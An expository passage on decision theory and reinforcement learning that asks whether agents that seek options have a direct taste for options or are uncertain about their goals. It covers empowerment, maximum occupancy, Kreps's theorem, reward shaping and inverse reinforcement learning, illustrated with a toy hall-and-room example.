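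In a world without chance, empowerment ranks states in the same order as counting does. As *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) notes, the agent moves to the state from which it can reach the most future states in a set number of actions. But chance can make the two rankings differ. Suppose reaching for *a* always works, while reaching for either *b* or *c* produces *b* or *c* with equal probability. The agent can still end up with any of three outcomes, but its actions have only two distinguishable effects, so the hall's empowerment falls to 1 bit. If every action produced one of the three outcomes at random, the hall's empowerment would be 0. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) connects this to the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on "learned helplessness", in which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random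 effects or none.

The measure also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it over sequences of actions that end at a planning horizon. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead and can wait wherever it is. From the doors it can reach six states: the doors, the room, the hall and the three outcomes. Its empowerment there is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. It can reach four states from the hall (2 bits) and two from the room (1 bit). An agent that always moves to the state with the highest empowerment would therefore stay at the doors forever.

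In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues simulated empowerment agents that looked five steps ahead in a grid of four rooms and needed food to keep moving. The agents preferred places from which they could reach many others, such as the middle of a room. They repeatedly left for food when their energy ran low and then returned. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also observes that such an agent may stay in a small area from which it can reach many states.

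### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a different objective, the *maximum occupancy principle*. Their agent tries to make its future as varied as possible. It gets more reward for an action the less likely it was to take that action, and it can also get more reward for an unlikely change of state. The average reward at each step is an *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. An outcome that is certain has entropy 0, and *n* equally likely outcomes have entropy equal to the logarithm of *n*.

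If only the variety of actions counts, the value of a state is:

value of a state = ln (sum, over the available actions, of exp(discount rate × expected value of the next state))

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) gives terminal states a value of 0 because the agent can produce no more variety after reaching one. If *a*, *b* and *c* are terminal, the hall is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the room is worth ln 1 = 0. These values equal the hall's and the room's empowerment, measured in natural logarithms instead of bits.

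However, the agent behaves differently from an empowerment maximiser because it gains from its options only by using them. It takes each action with a probability proportional to that action's exponential term in the formula. With a discount rate of 0.9, it goes through the right-hand door about 73 per cent of the time. It enters the room the other 27 per cent of the time, even though the room is worth less, because always taking the same door would make its behaviour less varied.

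When this agent must commit, it takes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, because each ends its future and so is worth 0 to it. If it could wait in the hall, it would have about a 77 per cent chance of doing so at each step, and would take an outcome on its fourth or fifth turn, on average. An empowerment maximiser that had to choose would also have no reason to prefer *b*. The counting agent takes *b* only because it prefers *b* to the other outcomes, as well as preferring larger option sets.

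An agent that values variety for its own sake can still pursue ordinary goods as means. In the four-room simulations, the maximum occupancy agent wandered widely when it had plenty of energy and headed straight for food when it had little. Anyone who saw the agent only when it was close to starving might conclude that food was its goal. The agent also avoids places that offer many actions if too many of those actions lead to death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a survival instinct that follows from the maximum occupancy principle. Kiefer argues that it depends on a constraint already implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states.

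Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared maximum occupancy with empowerment in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agents could tell whether a source had food only by going there. Maximum occupancy agents travelled between the two corners, while empowerment agents mostly stayed near one of them. Both objectives value the hall above the room, but empowerment rewards an agent for having options, while maximum occupancy rewards it for using them.

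### Soft value: a borderline case

Many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy term to an ordinary reward, an approach known as *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning. The agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its choice of action, multiplied by a number called the *temperature*. For a choice among final outcomes, the most it can achieve is the *soft value* of the set:

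soft value = temperature × ln (sum, over the options, of exp(value of the option ÷ temperature))

At a temperature of 1, the soft value of the hall is ln(e⁶ + e¹⁰ + e³), or about 10.02. At a temperature of 5, it is about 12.6. A set containing only *b* has a soft value of 10 at any temperature, so *a* and *c* add about 0.02 at a temperature of 1 and 2.6 at a temperature of 5. As the temperature approaches 0, the soft value approaches the value of the best option, and the agent becomes a goal agent. At very high temperatures, the soft value depends mostly on the number of options. Above a temperature of about 7.7, the agent prefers {*a*, *c*} to {*b*}.

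The soft value of 12.6 is close to the mixed agent's 12, but part of it comes from the entropy of the agent's choice. At a temperature of 5, the agent takes *b* 59 per cent of the time, *a* 26 per cent and *c* 15 per cent. Its expected reward is about 7.9, and entropy adds the other 4.7. If the agent had to take *b* every time, the entropy would be 0 and the hall would be worth 10, whereas the mixed agent can take *b* every time and keep its bonus.

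By a strict reading, this is a direct preference for options, because the objective gives the hall a value beyond the reward of whichever option the agent will take. It even values duplicates, so at a temperature of 5, a second action that led to *b* would raise the value of {*b*} from 10 to about 13.5. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that most research in this area uses entropy to help agents learn, while reward remains the main drive of behaviour. When they wanted a simulated four-legged robot to follow the maximum occupancy principle, they took a standard method of this kind and set the rewards to zero.

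A small change to the entropy term can remove the preference for options or reverse it. Some methods measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, instead of how unpredictable it is. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that if the default is to take every available action equally often, this amounts to subtracting the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy. Without any rewards, the hall and the room are then both worth 0. With the rewards restored and a temperature of 5, the hall is worth about 7.1 and the room 6. The agent still prefers the hall to the room, but it would prefer a room containing only *b* to both.

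## Why uncertainty about goals looks like a taste for options

The uncertain agent chooses a door before it learns how much it values each outcome. Its objective contains no bonus for having options, yet it can rank option sets exactly as the counting agent does. This follows from a theorem Kreps proved in 1979, which limits what anyone can learn about an agent's motives from the option sets it prefers.

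### Kreps's theorem

Kreps considers a person who first chooses a set of options and later chooses one option from it. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak. She may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only salad or only steak. Kreps's data include her choice of restaurant but not what she orders there.

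He assumes that she has a complete and transitive ranking of all the sets one can form from a finite list of options, and that the ranking meets two axioms:

- A set is at least as good as each of its subsets.
- If adding B to A makes A no better, then adding B still makes no difference once A also contains C.

To see why the second axiom is plausible, suppose the diner would like steak at least as much as soup in every mood. Soup then adds nothing to a menu with steak on it, and adding salad doesn't change that, since the steak is still there. *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities* (Nehring and Puppe, 1999) states the equivalent condition that an option that improves a set must also improve every subset of it.

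Kreps's theorem is that a ranking meets both axioms if and only if one can write it in this form:

value of a set = the sum, over subjective states, of the utility of the set's best option in that state

A *subjective state* is one way the agent's tastes might turn out. The formula has no separate probabilities because one can treat the states as equally likely, or multiply each state's utilities by its probability. POWER, an average over reward functions, has a similar form. The states can also stand for circumstances instead of tastes. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of finding *b* gone, *b* was worth 10 in one state and nothing in the other.

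It is easy to check that any such sum meets the axioms. If adding B to A makes no difference, then in every state something in A is at least as good as everything in B, and adding C cannot change that. The surprising part is that the two axioms are enough to guarantee that suitable states exist. Nehring and Puppe's version of the proof builds the states from the ranking itself:

1. Take any set A and combine all the sets that contain A and are exactly as good as A. By Kreps's second axiom, the combined set is also exactly as good as A. Call it A's closure.
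2. Define a state in which every option inside A's closure is worth 0 and every option outside it is worth 1. Do this for every set.
3. Suppose C contains D and is strictly better than D. Then C cannot fit inside D's closure, so there is a state in which C's best option is worth 1 and D's is worth 0.
4. Suppose instead that C contains D and is no better. If D is worth 0 in some state, it lies inside the closure that defines that state. Adding C to D made no difference, so adding C to the closure makes none either. C therefore lies inside the closure too, and is also worth 0.

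A larger set is therefore strictly better than a set it contains exactly when it is better in at least one state. Kreps shows that one can also choose the utilities so that their sum correctly orders two sets when neither contains the other.

### Two uncertain agents and one ranking

Suppose that exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c* will turn out to pay 10 and the other two will pay 0, and that the uncertain agent gives each a probability of one third. A set with *n* options contains the winning one with probability *n*/3, so the agent values it at 10*n*/3:

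| Option sets | Uncertain agent | Counting agent |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 10 | 3 |
| {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*} | 6.67 | 2 |
| {*a*}, {*b*}, {*c*} | 3.33 | 1 |

The two agents rank these seven sets the same way. If both maximise expected value, they also rank gambles over the sets the same way, because the uncertain agent's value for each set is the same multiple of the counting agent's. For example, both are indifferent between a pair of options for certain and a coin toss between the hall and the room.

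The uncertain agent does not need a taste for flexibility to behave like this. *Decision Flexibility* (Chávez and Shachter, 1995) measures how "brittle" a decision is by how far it falls short, on average, of the best decision for each circumstance. For the uncertain agent, the average shortfall is 0 for the hall and 6.67 for the room. Chávez and Shachter prove that the least brittle decision is always the one with the highest expected utility, so an agent that only maximises expected utility will also make the most flexible choice on this measure.

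The ranking does rule out a goal agent that knows both what it wants and what will be available. Such an agent would never rank {*a*, *b*} strictly above both {*a*} and {*b*}. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain that Kreps took a desire for flexibility to reveal uncertainty about later preferences. They then use the counting agent's ranking to show that it does not reveal what the agent is uncertain about. With their numbers rescaled, a quite different agent expects one of three tastes, each with probability one third:

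| Possible taste | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* first, then *c* | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| *b* first, then *a* | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| *c* first, then *b* | 0 | 5 | 10 |

This agent values any single option at 5, any pair at 8.33 and the full set at 10, so it also ranks sets by size. But it expects that it will always have a second choice, while the original agent expects two of the outcomes to be equally useless.

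### Every preference for larger sets has an uncertain twin

The match between the uncertain agent and the counting agent does not depend on these particular numbers. If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking and strictly prefers each set to all of its smaller subsets, for whatever reason, its ranking meets both of Kreps's axioms. The first follows directly from that preference. For the second, suppose that adding B to A makes A no better. Any new option would have improved A, so everything in B was already in A. Adding B to A and C together therefore changes nothing either.

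By Kreps's theorem, there is therefore another agent, the first agent's *uncertain twin*, that ranks all the sets in the same way but values them only for what it might later choose. Kraus and Sagi (2002) make the same criticism of Kreps's theory in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, saying that it cannot exclude an agent that "simply prefers choice sets with higher cardinality regardless of their content". An observer who sees only rankings of sets cannot tell the twins apart, however many rankings there are. The observer would need to change something else, for example by telling both agents what the outcomes will be worth before they choose a set.

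The mixed agent has a twin too, although it cares about which options it has as well as how many. With a bonus of 1, it values {*b*} at 10, {*a*, *c*} at 7 and the hall at 12. Its twin gets 12 from a good outcome and 0 from a bad one, and has these beliefs about which outcomes will be good:

| Good outcomes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only *b* | 5/12 |
| *a* and *b* | 3/12 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 2/12 |
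| Only *a* | 1/12 |
| Only *c* | 1/12 |

The set {*b*} contains a good outcome with probability 10/12, so the twin values it at 10. The set {*a*, *c*} lacks one only if *b* alone is good, so the twin values it at 7. The twin's values for the other five sets also match the mixed agent's, so the twin's probabilities account for the mixed agent's bonus.

Some agents that are indifferent to certain added options also rank states the same way as an agent that is uncertain about its goals. For example, an agent that counts options but stops at two ranks the hall, where all three outcomes are available, equal to a state that offers any two. An agent that expects exactly one of the three outcomes to turn out useless, but doesn't know which, has the same ranking because it needs only two options to be safe. Empowerment also matches the ranking of an agent with uncertain goals in a world without chance,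 because there it ranks states as counting options does.

If an agent's ranking of sets breaks one of Kreps's axioms, uncertainty about goals alone cannot explain it. Suppose an agent values options only when it has at least three, perhaps because it thinks a choice between two is not much of a choice. It is indifferent between {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}, but strictly prefers {*a*, *b*, *c*} to {*a*, *c*}. An agent that values sets only for what it might choose could not rank them this way, because if *b* is never better than *a*, adding *c* cannot make *b* useful. Rankings of sets can therefore sometimes reveal a direct preference for options, but only one of an unusual kind. Nehring and Puppe argue that Kreps's second axiom, which this agent breaks, is reasonable even for someone who values diversity of options in itself. Any diversity in a small set is also present in a larger set that contains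 it, so an option that adds diversity to the larger set must also add it to the smaller one.

### Probabilities or attributes

The formula in Kreps's theorem doesn't have to describe uncertainty. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, studies bets whose prizes are option sets, such as the hall if it rains and the room if it does not, and shows when an agent's choices among such bets amount to maximising expected indirect utility. The working-paper version, *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, gives a second interpretation of the same theorem, in which the agent has an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice and the value of a set is a sum over attributes.

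The mixed agent's twin shows how to move between the two interpretations. Where the mixed agent assigns a probability of 5/12 to only *b* being good, its twin gives a weight of 5 to an attribute that only *b* has. Where the mixed agent assigns a probability of 3/12 to *a* and *b* both being good, the twin gives a weight of 3 to an attribute those two share. The remaining rows become attributes with weights of 2, 1 and 1. A set's value is the sum of the weights of the attributes found in at least one of its options, with each weight counted once. The set {*a*, *c*} is then worth 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, as before, but the calculation involves no uncertainty.

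Dekel and colleagues note that Nehring considers only states with two levels of utility, such as good and bad in the table, and that he proves a uniqueness result for this case. But even when the weights are unique, one can interpret them either as probabilities of wanting something or as how much the agent values having it available.

Nehring and Puppe add another interpretation, in which the states are reasonable points of view. An option might add value to a set because some reasonable preference would rank it first, even if the agent is certain it will never have that preference. They also mention someone who enjoys imagining all the things they could do, while knowing they won't do them.

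They suggest a condition, "closedness under compromise", for distinguishing the interpretations. If two preference orderings are possible, an ordering between them should be possible too. They find this natural when "possible" means "reasonable" but less natural when it means "probable". Someone who expects either to love skiing or to hate it need not expect to be lukewarm about it.

This condition does not distinguish the counting agent from an agent that is uncertain about which option will yield 10, because it applies only to rankings and the two agents have the same ranking. Nehring and Puppe prove that a ranking can meet the condition exactly when orderings without ties can represent it. The three tastes in the example from Dekel and colleagues have no ties and produce the counting agent's ranking, so that ranking meets the condition.

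### Adding lotteries to the sets

Dekel and colleagues learn more about an agent by including lotteries among its options. Suppose one set contains *a* and a coin toss between *b* and *c*. A second set has the same two options plus a coin toss between *a* and *b*. The agent chooses a set, learns its tastes, and then picks an option from that set. If the option is a coin toss, the agent tosses the coin last.

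The original uncertain agent gains nothing from the extra coin toss. If *a* turns out to be worth 10, it takes *a*. If *b* is, either coin toss gives it a half chance of getting *b*, and if *c* is, it takes the toss between *b* and *c*. Both sets are therefore worth 6.67 to it. The agent with three possible tastes does gain. If it likes *b* best and *a* second, the extra toss is worth 7.5 to it on average, while each of the other options is worth 5. It therefore values the first set at 7.5 and the second at 8.33. The two agents rank sets of plain outcomes in the same way but can rank sets that include lotteries differently.

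Dekel and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each of the agent's possible later preferences obeys expected utility theory, the agent's ranking of sets of lotteries determines an essentially unique list of those preferences, or states. The number of states measures how uncertain the agent is about its later preferences. Their result also covers agents that sometimes prefer a smaller set, such as a diner who would rather not see the dessert menu. The ranking also determines in which states such an agent would want to restrict itself.

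The main condition is that letting the agent randomise between options it already has must not change the set's value. An agent that cares only about what it will get should meet this condition, because a coin toss between two options is never better than the better of the two. A counting agent that treated each lottery as a separate option would fail it, because it would value {*a*, *b*} at 2 and the same set with a coin toss between *a* and *b* at 3.

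However, it is easy to design a direct preference for options that also passes this test. Suppose an agent scores a set by adding up the highest probability with which it can get each outcome. The set containing *a* and the toss between *b* and *c* then scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. Adding the toss between *a* and *b* leaves the score at 2, because the agent could already get *a* for certain and *b* half of the time. This agent ranks every set of lotteries as the original uncertain agent does, since the uncertain agent's value is always 10/3 times the score. We can therefore use lotteries to work out which later preferences an agent must expect if uncertainty explains its ranking, but not to establish that uncertainty is the explanation.

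Dekel and colleagues' argument for their stronger independence axiom also assumes that sets matter only through later choices. The axiom treats a gamble between two sets as equivalent to a single set of combined lotteries. Their reason is that the agent would end up with the same chances of each outcome either way, whatever its tastes turned out to be. An agent that valued the sets themselves could reasonably reject that argument.

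### Adding what the agent later chooses

The agent's preferences over sets of lotteries also don't determine its probabilities. A state may matter to the agent because it is likely or because the stakes in it are high, and only the product of probability and stakes affects how the agent ranks sets. Suppose *a* has a 1/6 chance of being the winning outcome and would be worth 20 if it won, while *b* and *c* each have a 5/12 chance and would be worth 8. Each outcome still contributes 3.33 to a set, so this agent agrees with the original uncertain agent about every set of outcomes or lotteries.

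Ahn and Sarver separate the two by also using data on how often the agent picks each option from each set. An agent for which *a*, *b* and *c* are equally likely to win will take *a* from the hall a third of the time, while the other agent will take it a sixth of the time. The frequencies show how likely each state is, and the ranking of sets shows how much is at stake in it. If one set of states can explain both the frequencies and the ranking, the combined data determine the agent's probabilities uniquely and its utilities up to a common scale and a constant in each state that doesn't affect its choices.

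Two conditions connect the agent's choices of sets with its later choices:

- If adding an option makes a set strictly better, the agent must sometimes choose that option from the enlarged set.
- If the agent sometimes chooses an added option, and not just to break a tie, adding the option must make the set strictly better.

Ahn and Sarver prove that, given the rest of their model, both conditions hold exactly when the agent correctly foresees its later tastes. An agent that meets the first condition but fails the second has overlooked some of its later tastes. For example, a diner might see no value in having salad on the menu and then order it.

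Under the first condition, options are not valuable in themselves, or as Ahn and Sarver write, "availability per se is not desirable". They show that in their setting the condition is equivalent to a principle they call *consequentialism*, under which the agent must be indifferent between two sets that lead to the same frequencies of later choices.

The counting agent from the room and the hall fails this test. It prefers {*a*, *b*} to {*b*}, but it always takes *b* from {*a*, *b*}. The uncertain agent has the same preference between the sets, but it takes *a* whenever *a* turns out to be the winner. Their choices from the larger set are the first evidence in the comparison that separates the two agents. Ahn and Sarver remark that an agent that wants options it never chooses may have "a pure preference for freedom of choice".

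The agent may also have been wrong about its future tastes. Ahn and Sarver suggest this explanation for a diner who chooses a restaurant because it serves both salad and steak and then orders steak every time. Or she may have been right that she would occasionally want salad, but the observer has not watched enough dinners to see her order it. Estimating how often an agent picks each option takes many observations, and Ahn and Sarver point out that an agent may learn from each later choice, which could change how it ranks the sets next time.

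Other papers use different data in place of later choices. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses bets on events that an observer can verify, and obtains unique beliefs about tastes given each event. *Preference for Flexibility from Incomplete Resolution of Uncertainty* (Lu and Rommeswinkel, 2022) varies the information an agent will receive as well as its option set. An agent should not care about being told something it already expects to learn before it chooses, so its preferences about information can reveal what it expects to learn. But the paper assumes that information matters only as a means to better choices, and so has no value when there is only one option. Like consequentialism, this is an assumption about motive that the agent's choices might contradict but could not prove.

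An agent with a direct preference for options can also meet both of Ahn and Sarver's conditions if its later choices vary. Suppose a counting agent has no favourite outcome and picks at random from its set. It takes each outcome from the hall a third of the time and each outcome from a pair half of the time. The uncertain agent chooses at the same rates, as long as it picks at random when neither outcome in its pair is the winner. The two agents then rank the seven sets the same way and have the same choice frequencies within each set.

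Entropy-regularised agents produce the same problem with realistic preferences. The agent with a temperature of 5, which chose *b* from the hall 59 per cent of the time, has an exact twin that starts with the values 6, 10 and 3 but expects each to shift by an independent random amount before it chooses. If the shifts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with an average of 0 and a scale of 5, the expected value of the best outcome in any set is exactly the set's soft value. The twin takes whichever outcome has become best, and it takes each outcome as often as the entropy-regularised agent does, but its choices are unpredictable because its tastes shift, not because its objective rewards unpredictability.

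## Whether the difference survives redescribing the outcomes

One objection is that the counting agent and the mixed agent do not have a special kind of objective. In a Markov decision process, the state determines the option set. The number of options is therefore a property of the state, and an objective that counts options is a reward function on states like any other. On this view, the mixed agent is a goal agent with an unusual goal.

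### Two ways to turn the mixed agent into a goal agent

The simplest way is to change one reward. If the goal agent's reward for being in the hall were 2 instead of 0, then without discounting the hall would be worth 2 + 10 = 12 and the room would still be worth 6. These are the mixed agent's values, and the definition of a reward function allows this change.

The other way is to leave the hall's reward at 0 and relabel the outcomes, so that taking *b* from three options and taking *b* with no alternative count as different outcomes:

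| Option set | Value of each relabelled outcome | Best |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *a* from three: 8; *b* from three: 12; *c* from three: 5 | 12 |
| {*a*, *c*} | *a* from two: 7; *c* from two: 4 | 7 |
| {*b*} | *b* with no alternative: 10 | 10 |

The mixed agent now values each set by its best member, as the goal agent does.

Sen gives a human example, which Gustafsson discusses. Two people go without food. One has nothing to eat, while the other has food but refuses it for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is in a better situation overall, because she could have eaten. But he notes that one could also describe their outcomes as different, since one is fasting and the other is starving.

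In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. He calls the result of a choice the *culmination outcome*, and the result together with how it was chosen the *comprehensive outcome*. The two hungry people have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. The objection is that an agent with a taste for options is a goal agent whose goal concerns comprehensive outcomes.

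However, comprehensive outcomes cover much more than the option set. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, who becomes a teacher. Perhaps a local chieftain pressured her to want this, or an official made the choice for her. Someone could object to both without caring how many occupations were open to her. Foster separates these cases from a comparison between two situations in which Jill becomes a civil engineer, her favourite occupation. In one, it is the only occupation available, and in the other, she chooses it from a wide range. Only this comparison isolates the value of having options.

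### Holding the outcome fixed

Gustafsson replies that a new label does not remove the dependence on alternatives. The reason fasting is better than starving is still that the person could have eaten. Calling the option "fasting" only moves this fact into its description. He therefore leaves information about alternatives out of his descriptions.

This suggests a test in which we describe the outcomes without mentioning the alternatives, keep the agent's outcome the same, and change only the alternatives. In Gustafsson's example, someone will buy insurance whether or not she is allowed to skip it. If freedom of choice has value for its own sake, it should be better overall for her to have the choice, other things being equal.

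Removing *a* and *c* from the hall costs the goal agent nothing if *b* is certain to be there, but it costs the mixed agent its bonus of 2. Relabelling does not hide this, because the table gives 12 for *b* from three options and 10 for *b* alone. We can write the value of taking outcome *x* from set *S* as follows:

- goal agent: value of *x*
- mixed agent: value of *x* + (number of options in *S* − 1)

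When *x* stays the same, the second formula changes with *S* and the first does not, whether we call the pair of *x* and *S* an outcome, a comprehensive outcome or a choice.

The test also shows what is wrong with simply giving the hall a reward of 2. In the original hall, an art lover that values seeing the paintings there at 2 has the same rewards as the mixed agent. After someone bricks up the exits to *a* and *c*, the hall is still worth 12 to the art lover but only 10 to the mixed agent. The mixed agent's reward for the hall drops from 2 to 0 because its option set depends on the rules for moving between states as well as on its current state. The art lover's reward function stays the same when those rules change.

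The objector can answer that a hall with three exits and a hall with one exit are different states, and give each its own reward. This is allowed, but the test then compares those two states and gives the same difference of 2.

### Who decides what counts as the same outcome

The reply depends on how we describe outcomes. If the description is so fine that every outcome includes the option set it came from, the test cannot be run, because changing the set always changes the outcome. Any list of values for option sets then fits a goal agent, since we can give every outcome taken from a set the value of that set. The claim that an agent cares only about outcomes would be true of every agent with such a list.

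If the description is too coarse, a goal agent can fail the test. Suppose *a* is a stove that heats the hall. Removing it makes the hall cold, so an agent that dislikes the cold would value the hall less, even if it never wanted to choose the stove. The description should say "*b*, in a warm hall". Discounting already required a similar refinement, because *b* after one step and *b* after two steps had different values. Temperature and delay are not facts about which alternatives the agent had, so the description can include them without presupposing the test's result.

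Someone may enjoy the feeling of having a choice, which is harder to classify because it is unclear whether the feeling belongs to the outcome. But a person can have this feeling without having the options. This would happen if someone secretly locked two of the exits and the person in the hall took *b* without ever finding out. If she would regard this as a loss when asked about it beforehand, she cared about the options themselves; otherwise, she wanted the feeling and valued the options as a means to it.

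Fasting is different because going without food counts as fasting only if one could have eaten. We can say that the religious person wants to fast and that food on the table makes this possible, or that she values not eating more when food is available. Both descriptions give the same preferences in every situation, so we cannot choose between them by observation, and the answer here depends on which one we use. Even so, her preference can depend on the alternatives without being a direct preference for more options, since a second dish on the table may add nothing to her fast.

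The number of options depends on the description too. Gustafsson notes that a person might face {get insurance, skip insurance} and {buy insurance, get free insurance, skip insurance} at the same time. The mixed agent's bonus is 1 under the first description and 2 under the second. Gustafsson suggests using whichever set offers the most valuable freedom. The goal agent doesn't need this rule, because describing getting insurance as one option or two does not change the best outcome it can get.

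A claim that an agent directly prefers having options is incomplete unless the person making it says how they are describing outcomes. Most disputes about the description concern things that can vary separately from the alternatives, such as warmth or a feeling, and varying them can settle the dispute. When the disputed thing can't vary separately, as with fasting, the dispute is about words.

### An option count that changes no decision

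An agent's reward function can count options at every step and still produce exactly the behaviour of a goal agent, so checking whether the function mentions the number of options is not enough to tell the two kinds of agent apart. This follows from a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to help a program learn, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999).

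Let N be the number of outcomes the agent can still bring about. It is 3 at the doors, 3 in the hall and 1 in the room. After the agent has taken an outcome there is nothing left to choose, so N is 0. Now add this to the reward for every move:

added reward = discount rate × N(next state) − N(present state)

Write γ for the discount rate and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through. The added rewards, discounted in the usual way, come to:

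[γN(s₁) − N(s₀)] + γ[γN(s₂) − N(s₁)] + γ²[γN(s₃) − N(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γN(s₁) and the second contributes −γN(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between each bracket and the next, so after T moves only γᵀN(s_T) − N(s₀) is left. N is never more than 3, so if γ is below 1, γᵀN(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. The total is then −N(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

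With a discount rate of 0.9, going to the hall adds 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 and taking *b* from there adds −3, for a total of −0.3 − 0.9 × 3 = −3. Going to the room adds −2.1 and taking *a* there adds −1, for a total of −2.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −3.

The theorem holds for any number attached to states, called a *potential*, not just N. Without discounting, the potential must also be 0 in the final state (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides on the paper). Using −N would turn every reward for gaining options into a penalty, and the agent would still make the same choices. The sign of an option term therefore does not show whether an agent seeks options or avoids them.

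A plain bonus for each option at every step has no such cancellation. Suppose the agent can reach *b* directly through the corridor, go through the hall, or wait in the hall forever. At a discount rate of 0.9, the totals from the doors are:

| Reward function | Corridor to *b* | Hall, then *b* | Wait in the hall forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Outcomes plus potential-based term | 6 | 5.1 | −3 |
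| Outcomes plus 1 per option per step | 12 | 13.8 | 30 |

The potential-based term lowers every total by 3, so the agent still takes the corridor. The plain bonus reverses the whole order. An agent with that bonus never takes *b*, because taking it would end the reward it gets for having options.

Randløv and Alstrøm made the same kind of mistake by accident in a 1998 experiment, which Klassen quotes. They trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not punishing it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. A potential-based reward prevents this, because the program loses as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling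 them by a positive number, may make the agent choose badly unless one assumes more about the environment.

The test of removing alternatives should use the agent's choices, not the values it assigns to states, and shaping gives another reason why. Klassen notes that a potential-based term lowers the value of each state by that state's potential. The hall is worth 9 without the term and 6 with it. If someone removes *a* and *c*, N falls to 1 and the hall's value rises to 8, which makes the agent seem to dislike options. But if it can choose between the full hall and an equally distant room with only *b*, both routes are worth 5.1, because the rewards for entering the two states offset the difference in their values. The agent is therefore indifferent, as a goal agent should be.

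Watching the agent learn may not help tell them apart either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner given a potential-based reward with one given no extra reward but higher initial value estimates for actions in high-potential states. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies they behave indistinguishably. If the potential is N, we could describe the same learner as receiving rewards based on its options or as starting with a guess that options are useful.

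### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the true one is only *partially identifiable*, even with more data of the same kind.

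*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what an agent's behaviour leaves unknown about its reward function. If an agent always acts optimally, its behaviour in one environment cannot distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions best. The reward functions of the original goal agent and the mixed agent are one such pair, since both agents enter the hall and take *b*. An entropy-regularised agent chooses better actions more often but not always, so its choice frequencies also show how much better one action is than another. But even perfect knowledge of those frequencies cannot rule out potential-based shaping, including shaping by the number of options.

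Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a version of this for entropy-regularised agents. Given the agent's policy in one environment and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward function over pairs of states and actions produces both. They explain this by counting unknowns. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find, but the policy provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves *n* unknowns, one for the value of each state.

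An observer who watches such an agent go to the hall therefore cannot infer that it assigns the hall a high value. The agent would behave the same way if the hall had a value of 0 and the moves into and out of it had suitable rewards. Cao and colleagues say the basic difficulty is separating immediate rewards from future ones. For the hall, this means separating a reward for being there from the value of the outcomes it leads to.

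Changing the environment can remove most of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under two discount rates, or under sufficiently different rules for moving between states, can reveal the reward function up to an added constant. In the shaping example, if the discount rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the added rewards stay the same, they total −1.8 on the way to *b* through the hall and −2.6 on the way to *a* through the room. They no longer cancel, so they can affect how often the agent takes each route.

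Two environments are not always enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when they are. Each environment adds one unknown value per state, so two environments with *n* states have 2*n* unknowns. The observations must determine all but one of them. One always remains undetermined, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what the agent does.

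In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study agents that act optimally and have a fixed reward for each state, and they let the observer design the environments. Some ambiguity is only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Behaviour can also never rule out that an agent has the same reward everywhere, because such an agent may do anything at all. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any rules for moving between states can remove the remaining ambiguity with a small number of experiments.

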